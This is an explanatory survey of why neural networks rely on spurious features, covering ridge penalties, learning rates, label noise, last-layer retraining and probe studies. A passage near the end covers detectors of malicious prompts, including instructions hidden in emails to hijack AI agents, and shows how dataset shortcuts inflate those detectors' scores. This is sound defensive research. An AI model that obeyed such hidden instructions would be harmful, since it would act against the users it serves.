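Model size cannot explain why networks of the same size differ in how much they rely on spurious features. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They added no ridge penalty and trained most of the networks until every training example was classified correctly. Across several network designs and datasets, higher learning rates gave better accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation. In one dataset, each image showed two handwritten digits side by side. The dimmer digit determined the label, and the brighter one agreed with the label in 97.5% of training images. Networks trained at high learning rates relied more on the dimmer digit.

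The effect also appeared in a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds, where the researchers measured worst-group accuracy. On ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, networks trained at high learning rates relied less on backgrounds and textures. However, training fails if the learning rate is too high.

Barsbey and colleagues propose that networks learn the spurious feature first and that a high learning rate then quickly makes their predictions more confident. The network becomes confidently wrong on the examples that contradict the feature, and these account for most of the loss. Suppose one example in 40 contradicts the feature, and the network relies on it completely. With the logistic loss and margins of +2 on the other 39 examples and −2 on the exception, the exception accounts for about 30% of the total loss. With margins of +5 and −5, it accounts for about 95%. The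 effect is like reweighting the exceptions, but without group labels. At a low learning rate, the network can memorise the exceptions while the pressure to stop relying on the feature is still weak.

In support of this, the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training correlated strongly with later accuracy. The researchers say a full explanation is still a long way off, but their experiments show that two networks with the same architecture and perfect training accuracy can rely on a spurious feature to very different degrees. This could not happen in minimum-norm linear regression, because any small enough learning rate leads to the same solution.

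#### A final rise under label noise

Larger models can also do worse even when the data has no spurious feature. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman found that when many training labels are wrong, test loss can rise again after the second descent, which they call the final ascent. When they widened a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, a ridge penalty of 0.0005 gave the usual double descent, but with a penalty of 0.001 the loss rose again at the largest widths. More data reduced the effect. With 60% wrong labels, it appeared when they trained on a twentieth of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training set, but not on half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10.

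Xue and colleagues explain that a stronger penalty makes this worse because it mainly helps networks of intermediate width, so the largest ones look worse by comparison. Their formula for random-features models suggests a further reason. When the model is very wide, doubling its width has about the same effect as halving the penalty, so a fixed penalty limits the fitting of noise less and less. At least in this theory, some of the harm comes from leaving the penalty unchanged as the model grows.

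Training methods designed for wrong labels did not remove the rise, and one of them made it appear at a lower noise level. Randomly removing some trainable weights helped. When labels were noisy enough, the best networks were wide and had many weights removed. An InceptionResNet-v2 trained on car photographs with real labelling mistakes also had its lowest test loss when the researchers kept an intermediate share of its weights. This harm appears in average test loss, so ordinary held-out data can reveal it.

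The table summarises how size affected error under these different conditions.

| Study | Training | What grew | Data used to measure error | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Reweighted | Classifier on fixed features, or whole network | Rare groups | Harmful |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Groups balanced by removing data | Same | Rare groups | Helpful |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary | Whole network, pretrained or not | Rare groups | Not harmful; helpful for pretrained models on two datasets |
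| *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* | Squared loss | Random features | Inputs from a new distribution | Never harmful past the threshold |
| Xue and colleagues | Noisy labels, often with a ridge penalty | Width | Same source | Can be harmful at the largest sizes |

### Relevance to language models

These results apply differently to pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Wilson notes that large language models are often not overparameterised. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters that reads 200 billion tokens once makes 20 predictions per parameter and never returns to an example it got wrong. Each batch of text is new to the model, so its loss on that batch is close to its loss on held-out text from the same source. Such a model does not reach the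 interpolation threshold, so most of the theory of exact fitting does not apply to it.

That fits the observation in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that published curves of language-model loss against size generally show no double descent. The transformer design does not prevent it, since Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in translation transformers trained on small datasets. Grokking likewise appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets, and attempts to reproduce it in realistic settings had failed by 2025, when *Not All Explanations* appeared.

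Training on each text only once limits how much a model memorises individual mistakes, but it does not remove a correlation that runs through the whole source, such as a phrase that usually accompanies a particular answer. A larger model might learn the exceptions to that correlation better, or it might learn the correlation itself more precisely. A smooth curve of average loss against model size is compatible with either.

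Fine-tuning can make exact fitting possible again. The same 10-billion-parameter model, trained for many passes over 5,000 labelled examples, has two million parameters per example and can probably fit every label, including wrong ones. Weighting rare examples more heavily may then have little effect, as in the image classifiers, unless training ends early. The learning rate and the quality of the pretrained features could matter as much as model size.

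The most direct evidence for larger models here comes from Pham and colleagues, whose larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in MultiNLI. But MultiNLI has about 390,000 training examples, far more than many fine-tuning sets, and BERT is much smaller than current language models. D'Amour and colleagues had also found that BERT models of the same size, with nearly equal test scores, differed greatly in their use of shortcuts. None of these experiments varied the size of a current language model while training it repeatedly on a small dataset, so we do not know how far the benefit of size extends to that case.

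## Validation loss and spurious reliance: the 2025 trade-off result

Several earlier explanations attribute the use of spurious features to a preference for small weights. Ridge regularisation creates this preference by adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss, and practitioners usually choose the penalty's strength by validation loss. In 2025, Bombari and Mondelli calculated how this strength affects a regression model's reliance on a spurious feature. They proved that, under certain conditions, the model relies on the spurious feature at the penalty strength that minimises in-distribution loss, and that a slightly stronger penalty would increase this reliance.

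### Swapping the core feature

In the paper's setting, each input has a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue water behind it. Only the core part and random noise affect the label. Each part has d numbers, so a linear model has 2d weights.

To measure reliance, Bombari and Mondelli keep the water but replace the boat with the foreground of an unrelated photograph, such as a truck. They then compare the model's output with the original label, "boat". Over many photographs, this gives

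C = covariance between the output for (new foreground, original background) and the original label

The new foreground carries no information about the original label, so any covariance must come from the background. A model that does not use the background has C = 0.

A large C guarantees errors on data in which the two features are independent. The correct output is the label of the new foreground, which is independent of the old label, so the more closely the output follows the old label, the less closely it can follow the new one. If outputs and labels both have mean zero and variance one, the mean squared error is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), or about 0.27 when C is 0.5.

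### No reliance without a penalty

Suppose there are more training examples than weights and no penalty. Write Z for the matrix of training inputs, with one row per example, and ε for the label noise. Least-squares regression then gives

fitted weights = true weights + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε

The true weights on the spurious inputs are zero, because the label does not depend on them. The second term averages to zero over the noise, however strongly the two features correlate, so C is zero on average. Regression estimates the effect of each input with the others held fixed, and the water has no effect on the label once the boat is fixed.

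In a single training set, the noise still puts some weight on the spurious inputs. For Gaussian inputs, Bombari and Mondelli proved that C is then at most of order (log d)/√d with high probability if the number of examples grows faster than d.

The argument also works only if the core and spurious features occupy separate inputs. If each input is the sum of a core value and a spurious value, as when colour and shape share the same pixels, even the true weights can give a non-zero C.

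### Two features and a penalty

An invented example shows what a penalty changes. The core feature has variance 1, the spurious feature has variance 4, and their correlation is 0.9, which makes their covariance 1.8. The label equals the core feature exactly, and there are enough data to ignore sampling error. The ridge penalty is λ = 0.1 per example, the same strength as the implicit penalty from the junk directions in the benign-overfitting example. The weights a (core) and b (spurious) that minimise the penalised loss solve

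1.1·a + 1.8·b = 1

1.8·a + 4.1·b = 1.8

which gives a ≈ 0.68 and b ≈ 0.14. Without the penalty, they would be 1 and 0. C is b times the covariance of the spurious feature with the label, or about 0.26.

The two features mostly rise and fall together. The combination 0.42 × core + 0.91 × spurious has a variance of 4.84, while the perpendicular combination, 0.91 × core − 0.42 × spurious, has a variance of only 0.16. The correct rule uses both combinations, and their contributions to the spurious weight, +0.38 and −0.38, cancel. Ridge regression multiplies each contribution by variance/(variance + λ), which is 98% for the first but only 61% for the second. The penalty therefore mainly weakens the combination that distinguishes the two features, and the incomplete cancellation leaves a spurious weight of 0.14.

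The table gives the excess squared error of this model, and of one with the same core weight and no spurious weight.

| Test data | Core weight 0.68 only | Core weight 0.68, spurious weight 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Features independent | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Correlation reversed | 0.10 | 0.35 |

On data from the same source, the spurious weight makes up for most of what the penalty removed from the core weight, so it lowers validation loss. On data from the other two sources, the spurious weight adds error.

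In this example, C rises with the penalty to a peak of about 0.48 at λ = 0.87, then falls because a strong penalty shrinks all the outputs. At λ = 10, C is down to 0.21, but the spurious weight (0.12) is now larger than the core weight (0.07). A low C can therefore mean either that a model uses the right feature or that its outputs are small.

### Correlation and simplicity

For many inputs and limited data, Bombari and Mondelli proved that C is close to the value this kind of calculation gives, with λ replaced by a larger number τ. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and n the number of examples, τ is the positive solution of

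1 − λ/τ = (1/n) · trace[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ]

Having few examples acts like an additional penalty. With more examples than weights, the effective penalty τ is at most λ/(1 − d/n), so with two examples per weight it is at most twice λ.

They then derived upper limits on C. One is the strength of the covariance between the two features, so without a correlation there is no reliance. Another shrinks as τ grows, which matches the fall in C under strong penalties. The third matters most when the penalty is small, and is proportional to

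τ · (V − S)/S

V is the largest variance of the spurious feature in any direction. S is the smallest variance it keeps in any direction once the core feature is known, so S is small when the core feature nearly determines the spurious one. In the two-feature example, V is 4, S is 0.76 and the limit is 0.43, while the actual C is 0.26. Lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce C to 0.03, and raising it to 0.99 would increase C to 0.66.

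Bombari and Mondelli interpret a large V to mean that the feature is simple. The pixels of a blue background change together from one photograph to the next, so a few directions account for most of the background's variance. Such a feature needs only small weights to have a large effect on the output.

They tested this with 400 core inputs and 400 spurious ones, keeping the total variance fixed while concentrating more of it in one spurious direction. With 2,000 examples and λ = 1, their formula gives a C of about 0.33 when V is 2 and 0.82 when V is 15. But they also kept S fixed, so raising V strengthened the correlation between that direction and the core feature from 0.87 to 0.98. If the correlation had stayed at 0.87, C would have reached only about 0.55, so concentrated variance accounts for less than half of the increase in this simulation and the stronger correlation accounts for the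 rest.

A second test used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. Bombari and Mondelli treated the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core feature and the border as the background, then added noise to the border to spread its variance over more directions. As the noise increased, C fell and the in-distribution loss rose. The division is crude because a boat can extend into the border, and the noise also hides information. Still, the regression model did worse on data from its training distribution when the background became harder to use.

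#### Stopping early

Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, so stopping it early resembles a ridge penalty. In the two-feature example, it learns the high-variance combination of the features about 31 times as fast as the low-variance one. If training stops when the model has learned nearly all of the high-variance combination and a quarter of the other, the core weight is 0.38 and the spurious weight is 0.29. With more training, the spurious weight would return to zero.

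This agrees with the 2019 results on Waterbirds, where both a strong ridge penalty and early stopping raised worst-group error under ordinary training. The Waterbirds networks were classifiers that learned their own features, so the regression theory is only a possible explanation for those results.

### The trade-off

A penalty also reduces the effect of label noise, which is why some penalty usually lowers the validation loss. Bombari and Mondelli compared this benefit with the growth of C. Their result has the following conditions:

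- The inputs are Gaussian, and their variance has fixed upper and lower limits in every direction.
- The label is a linear function of the core inputs plus independent noise of variance σ².
- The numbers of inputs and examples are both large, with more examples than weights (2d < n).
- The core inputs are uncorrelated with one another and each have variance 1.
- There are enough examples per weight. If s and v are the largest and smallest variances of the inputs in any direction, 2d/n must be at most (v/4) times the smaller of 1 and (2s/σ²)/(s/v + 1)².

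As λ rises from zero, the in-distribution loss falls at first, and beyond some point it only rises. C starts at zero and is still rising at that point. The λ that minimizes in-distribution loss is therefore in a range where C is positive and increasing.

For the standard settings of Bombari and Mondelli's simulation, with 800 weights, the last condition requires about 230,000 examples, yet the trade-off already appeared with 1,000 and 2,000. It also appeared in linear regression on Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten zeros and ones in which about 93% of the zeros were blue and 93% of the ones red. In both cases, strengthening the penalty over a range around λ = 0.1 lowered the test loss and raised C. The condition therefore seems to be needed more for the proof than for the effect to occur. Bombari and Mondelli note that standard image datasets have many more examples than inputs. However,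 neighbouring pixels are so alike that v is probably tiny, so these datasets are unlikely to meet the condition either.

#### Reliance and error under shift

A penalty that increases C can still reduce the error on data from a new source. Suppose the two-feature example has only 100 training points and label noise of variance 8. The penalty that minimizes in-distribution loss is then about 0.1. The table gives approximate excess errors, averaged over training sets.

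| Test data | No penalty | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Features independent | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Correlation reversed | 1.52 | 0.94 |

The penalty raises the average C from 0 to 0.26 but lowers the error in all three rows. Without the penalty, the spurious weight averages zero across training sets, but in any one set it is typically about 0.32 above or below zero. That is more than the systematic 0.14 the penalty adds.

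Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, proved a general result that covers this case. When the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the label does not, and there are more examples than weights, the best penalty for the new data is still positive. If that relation changes, the best penalty can be negative, which enlarges the weights instead of shrinking them.

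Bombari and Mondelli found that C and the error on independent features followed similar trends. But in those experiments they varied the data and kept the penalty λ at 1, so the results do not show that the two rise together as λ increases. Their theorem establishes a conflict between in-distribution loss and C. The losses on the two sources may also conflict, depending on the noise and the amount of data.

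The conflict shrinks as the training set grows. If the noisy example had 10,000 training examples instead of 100, the penalty with the lowest in-distribution loss would be about 0.001, and C would be about 0.004. The core feature contains all the information in the inputs about the label, so with enough data, the model with the lowest validation loss relies almost entirely on that feature.

### Very wide models without a penalty

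Bombari and Mondelli also trained two-layer neural networks with 300 hidden units on Color-MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 boats and trucks. Unlike in linear regression, C stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty. They analysed random-features models to explain this.

They proved that a very wide random-features model with penalty λ makes nearly the same predictions on new inputs as linear regression with the penalty

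λ̃ = (2d/n) · (q/m²) + (2d/p) · (λ/m²)

Here p is the number of random features. The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input, can be written as a straight line plus a curved remainder. m is the slope of the line, and q is the variance of the remainder when the input is Gaussian with variance 1. Because the activation function is not a straight line, q is positive, so λ̃ is positive even when λ is zero.

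The reason is similar to the one for junk directions. Minimum-norm regression depends on the similarity the model computes between each pair of training examples. The linear part of the activation gives the same similarities as linear regression. The nonlinear part adds a nearly constant amount to each example's similarity with itself and almost nothing to its similarity with others. Ridge regression makes the same change. The wide model can therefore fit every training label, including wrong ones, while its predictions on new inputs match those of a ridge regression that does not fit every label.

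With λ = 0, the formula does not contain p, so once a model is wide enough for the theorem to apply, making it wider has almost no effect on C. C depends instead on how curved the activation is and on the number of examples per input. The result therefore gives a reason why overparameterised models rely on spurious features, but it does not predict that the largest ones rely on them most.

The researchers checked this in a simulation with 20,000 random features, 800 inputs and 2,000 examples. For the tanh activation, q/m² is roughly 0.1, so λ̃ is about 0.04 without any explicit penalty, and their formula for C gives about 0.14. For a nearly linear activation with q/m² of 0.01, the formula gives about 0.02. In the simulation, C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the nearly linear activation.

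Earlier researchers had proved that the two kinds of model have the same training and test errors, but models with equal test errors can use different features. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the models' individual predictions match, including on inputs from a different source, so the result also applies to photographs with swapped foregrounds.

The theorem requires an activation with f(−u) = −f(u), such as tanh, and a width that grows faster than n·(ln n)⁴. For 2,000 examples, that expression is about 6.7 million, so the match at 20,000 features is an experimental result. The bound on the difference between the two models' predictions also tightens slowly. One of its terms shrinks as d^(−1/8), ignoring logarithms, so halving that term takes 256 times as many inputs.

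The theorem does not cover the neural networks that prompted this analysis, because they used a different activation function (ReLU) and had both layers trained. At high penalties, their C fell towards zero, as it did in the regression models. A network trained on all ten coloured digits gave similar curves. On CIFAR-10 images with added textures that matched the label, C rose only mildly before it fell.

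### When a penalty removes a spurious direction

A ridge penalty weakens what the model has learned along low-variance directions. In the two-feature example, such a direction held the information that separates the core feature from the spurious one. In other cases, a low-variance direction can hold a spurious correlation, and then the penalty helps.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found this in linear probes, which are regressions that predict a quantity from a neural network's internal activations. They fitted probes to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from 4,096 activations in the language model Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the language model's prediction of the birth decade changed to match.

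| Probe | Error in predicting the birth year | Error in the decade after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |

The probe without a penalty predicted birth years better, but replacing the activations' component along its direction had no effect. The penalty roughly halved the error after the replacement, though stronger penalties increased it again.

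The explanation follows from a formula for the weight on each independent direction:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the direction + λ/n)

Here λ is the total penalty. If the variance is tiny, even a small chance covariance produces a large weight, unless λ/n limits it. Emneby and colleagues call a direction spurious if it correlates with the target but changing it does not change the network's output as it should. Bombari and Mondelli's spurious features have high variance and a real correlation with the label, so the two results do not conflict.

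Emneby and colleagues measured the birth-year errors on the same people they used to fit the probes, so testing on held-out people might have revealed some of the problem. In their other test, on a small transformer, they fitted the probe to every possible input sequence of up to eight symbols, so held-out data could not have helped. The probe without a penalty again predicted its target best but failed when they used it to change the network's output.

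### Two explanations compared

Sagawa and colleagues explained spurious reliance by the number of training points a model has to memorise. Their explanation, like the ridge account, starts from a preference for a small sum of squared weights. Under both accounts, breaking the correlation in the training data, for instance by deleting majority examples, should remove the reliance.

The accounts differ on why the spurious feature allows smaller weights. In the memorisation account, it fits more of the training examples, which leaves fewer to memorise. In the ridge account, the spurious feature has an advantage even if no example is an exception, because it varies more or because telling it apart from the core feature takes large weights. The ridge account also fits Puli and colleagues' example, where using the core feature would leave nothing to memorise.

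The two papers also define "spurious" differently. For Bombari and Mondelli, the spurious feature adds no information about the label once the core feature is known. For Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature is a noisy measurement of the label, so the spurious feature does add information. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, the core feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. With unlimited data and no penalty, regression gives the core feature a weight of 0.26 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.59. The zero-reliance result does not hold here, and more data from the same source would not help, because the most accurate linear predictor for that source uses the spurious feature.

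*How spurious features are memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, uses a third definition, in which spurious features are uncorrelated with the learning task. A model can memorise such a feature along with a training example, but the feature does not help it predict new labels, so memorising it is closer to fitting noise.

The two accounts seem to disagree about regularisation, but their training losses explain much of the difference. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a strong ridge penalty reduced worst-group error. Their loss gave every group equal weight, which removes the correlation from the loss, so a penalty that prevents memorisation pushes the model towards the core feature. Bombari and Mondelli used the ordinary loss, which still contains the correlation, and in their theory a penalty increases C until the penalty becomes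 quite strong.

Both mechanisms could operate in the same photographs. A bird may be small or partly hidden, so the background adds information about its type. The background may also vary in simpler ways than the bird does. The experiments on Waterbirds and CIFAR-10 did not measure how much each mechanism contributes.

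## Testing which features a model uses, 2022 to 2026

The penalty that gives the lowest validation loss can make a model rely more on a spurious feature, so researchers need other tests of which features a model uses. The simplest test compares models by worst-group accuracy on held-out examples, which requires a group label for each example.

### Worst-group validation

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared average and worst-group accuracy for nine training methods. The table gives the test accuracies of five of them, in per cent. Just Train Twice trains a second network with extra weight on the examples that a first network got wrong. Neutralizing Spurious Features is Li and colleagues' own method.

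| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Neutralizing Spurious Features | None | 95.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 84.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 94.2 | 92.9 | 91.3 | 88.3 |
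| Group DRO | Training and validation | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Someone choosing by average accuracy would pick ordinary training on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Choosing by worst-group accuracy instead lowers average accuracy by 3.1 points on Waterbirds and raises worst-group accuracy by 20.3 points. On CelebA, it lowers the average by 2.7 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 41.7. The average can fall further, as it did on a set of chest X-rays, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 74.5% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 78.9%.

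Models with the same average accuracy can have different worst-group accuracies. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, ordinary training and last-layer retraining both averaged 82.1%, but worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with ordinary training and 74.7% with retraining. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 had the same average as the one in the table, but its worst-group accuracy was 12.6 points lower.

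The main limit on testing accuracy by group is the need for group labels. Someone has to suspect that a model uses the background before anyone can label images by background. Measuring accuracy on rare groups also requires a lot of data. Estimating one group's accuracy to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take about 385 examples. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a random sample with the same proportions would need about 33,000 images to include 385 of them.

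With many small groups, the worst score can also be too low by chance. If a model is 80% accurate on each of 16 separate groups and the validation set has 100 examples of each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 73%.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out that nearly all methods in this field use group labels somewhere, if only to choose settings. Li and colleagues list Just Train Twice as needing no group labels, but its developers tuned it on validation data that had them. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labelled validation data should also use it to improve the model.

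### Retraining the last layer

Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard its output layer and freeze the rest. The frozen part turns each image into a list of numbers, the image's representation.
3. Build a small balanced dataset from held-out images, by subsampling every group to the size of the smallest.
4. Fit a new output layer to the representations of these images, using logistic regression.

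Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights. They had to tune only the strength of a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which lets the new layer ignore many of its inputs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on each dataset.

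A hypothetical representation with two numbers shows how this can work. One number is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the other is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The original output layer gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Retraining the output layer on balanced data leaves the representation unchanged. The background carries no information about the label in that data, so the new layer gives it a weight near zero, and the same bird scores about +1.

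The frozen layers must therefore have already contained usable information about the birds, but the old output layer gave it too little weight. In this sense, a network has "learned" a feature if a simple classifier can read it from the representation, and "uses" the feature if changing that feature changes the output. Worst-group accuracy depends on which features the network uses, so a low score does not show that the network failed to learn the core feature.

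The Waterbirds network had been trained on ImageNet photographs, so it may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images made of two stacked pictures. The lower picture determined the label, and the spurious feature was a handwritten 0 or 1 above it. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new output layer could predict the lower picture's class almost as well as a network trained without the digit.

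When the two pictures always agreed, the original networks got every mismatched image in the worst group wrong. Networks with a retrained last layer still did well if the lower picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than a 0 or 1. Retraining the last layer cannot supply a feature that the earlier layers never extracted.

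#### Where the improvement comes from

Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that it helped because the held-out images were new to the network. The network might give all training images of a class nearly the same representation, dominated by the majority group, while the representations of unseen images stayed spread out. They looked for this clustering on four datasets and did not find it within the usual training time.

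They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training data and the retraining data. Retraining the last layer produced significant gains only when the retraining data were more balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. A network with a retrained last layer scored about as well on its worst group as a network trained entirely on data as balanced as the retraining set.

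Methods that seem to work without balanced data often balance the data indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Minority examples more often have a low p, so they gain weight.

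Equal groups are not always the best choice, however. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

#### What earlier layers contribute

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the damage from spurious features lies in the last layer. They trained pairs of pretrained networks that differed only in their data. One was trained on clean data, in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label, and the other on skewed data, in which the two almost always matched. On clean Waterbirds test images, an 18-layer network had an error of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. Keeping the skewed network's other layers and training a new last layer on clean images removed 67% of the difference, leaving an error of about 7.4%.

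Replacing the last layer in this way removed 67% to 88% of the extra error across three datasets and four network designs. The rest came from earlier layers, which this method does not change.

In the reverse experiment, a last layer trained on skewed images added almost no error when the earlier layers had trained on clean Waterbirds images. Correcting either the last layer or the earlier layers removes most of the added error, so it makes little sense to attribute that error to one layer.

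Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Fitting the new classifier to features selected from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that representations from earlier layers are often far more useful on data from a new source. A poor result from last-layer retraining can therefore mean that the information is still in earlier layers.

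### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change that feature in an input, hold the others fixed, and record whether the output changes. Bombari and Mondelli's measure C does this by swapping the foreground of a photograph. This kind of test needs no second data source, but someone must know which feature to change and be able to change it without altering the others.

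Kirichenko and colleagues applied the idea to nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs. They froze a pretrained network and fitted an output layer to the original images. The network then classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background but only 86% on backgrounds taken at random from other images. Many of its errors were on objects it could recognise without a misleading background. Refitting the output layer on images with random backgrounds improved accuracy on both tests. When the refitting data also included original images, accuracy on the original photographs dropped slightly, because their backgrounds help to predict the class.

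Removing a feature can give a different result from swapping it. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on four versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on birds against the usual backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Training images | Usual backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird | 91.9 | 94.7 |
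| Background matches bird in 95% of images | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

On grey backgrounds, all four networks perform almost equally well. The third network was trained without any mismatched images, yet it could recognise the birds once the background was removed. A test that only removes the background would not detect this network's heavy reliance on the background.

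A drop in accuracy after a background swap shows that the background affects the output, but not that the training correlation is the reason. The network in the last row trained on images without backgrounds, so it cannot have learned a link between birds and backgrounds from them. It still did only slightly better on the usual backgrounds than the network trained with a 95% match, probably because it had not learned to ignore scenery.

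Blacking out the digit in the stacked pictures does not remove all evidence about it, because the network still receives the blank half as input. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat the blank half as a 1 and keep relying on it.

Other tests put two features in conflict. Researchers have combined the shape of one object with the texture of another in a single image, then counted how often a network's answer matches the shape. A standard 50-layer ImageNet network's answer matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting only the output layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%, so part of the preference for texture comes from the output layer and much of the rest from earlier layers.

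### Holding out a whole source

When nobody knows which feature to change, testing on a second source of data may reveal the problem. Leave-one-source-out testing trains a model on all sources except one, tests it on the excluded source, and repeats this for each source. It needs a source label for each example, but these labels usually take much less work to collect than group labels.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested linear classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI agent. The roughly 105,000 prompts came from 18 public datasets. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the label right by recognising the dataset.

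Fomin scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 after leaving whole datasets out of training, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

The drop varied widely between datasets. Accuracy on one fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the classifier had not trained on it, and on another only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The base model also mattered. Without training on a dataset of attacks on AI agents, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks and the one built on the small Qwen-3.5-2B detected none, although both had cross-validation AUCs above 0.99.

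#### Coefficient retention

To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zero, each ideally standing for one concept. A linear classifier gives each of these features a weight. If w is a feature's weight after training on all the datasets, and w₋ᵢ its weight when dataset i is left out, then

retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ/w over all datasets i

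Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which becomes 1.9 without one dataset, 1.8 without another and 0.3 without a third. Its retention is 0.15, so its weight depends mostly on the third dataset. A negative retention means that the feature switches from evidence for malice to evidence against it, or the reverse.

Fomin treated features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. This threshold flagged 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The threshold is arbitrary, and the share flagged ranged from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 flagged Llama features were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple check of how well each feature separates the classes would not have flagged them.

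Removing the 14 features changed the classifier's AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the flagged features cause the drop. A feature can also have low retention without being spurious, for example if the excluded dataset is the only one with a certain kind of attack.

The test as a whole has the same problem. An excluded dataset may differ from the others in its formatting, which a good classifier should ignore, or contain a new type of attack that no classifier could have learned from the others. The drop in accuracy combines the effects of both.

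Fomin also found that the directions in the activations that identify the dataset partly overlap with those that identify malice. Removing the 16 most dataset-specific directions raised accuracy on one excluded dataset by 21.4 points, lowered it on another by 34.4, and lowered it slightly overall. Six other standard remedies did not close the gap either.

### Warning signs in the representation

Stress tests like those D'Amour and colleagues ran on networks trained with different random seeds require someone to choose what to test. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs they could detect using only data from the original source.

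Researchers trained many networks on CIFAR-10, all with training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. To see how well each network's features carried over to new classes, they froze the network and trained a new output layer on images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with similar CIFAR-10 accuracy differed greatly on this test.

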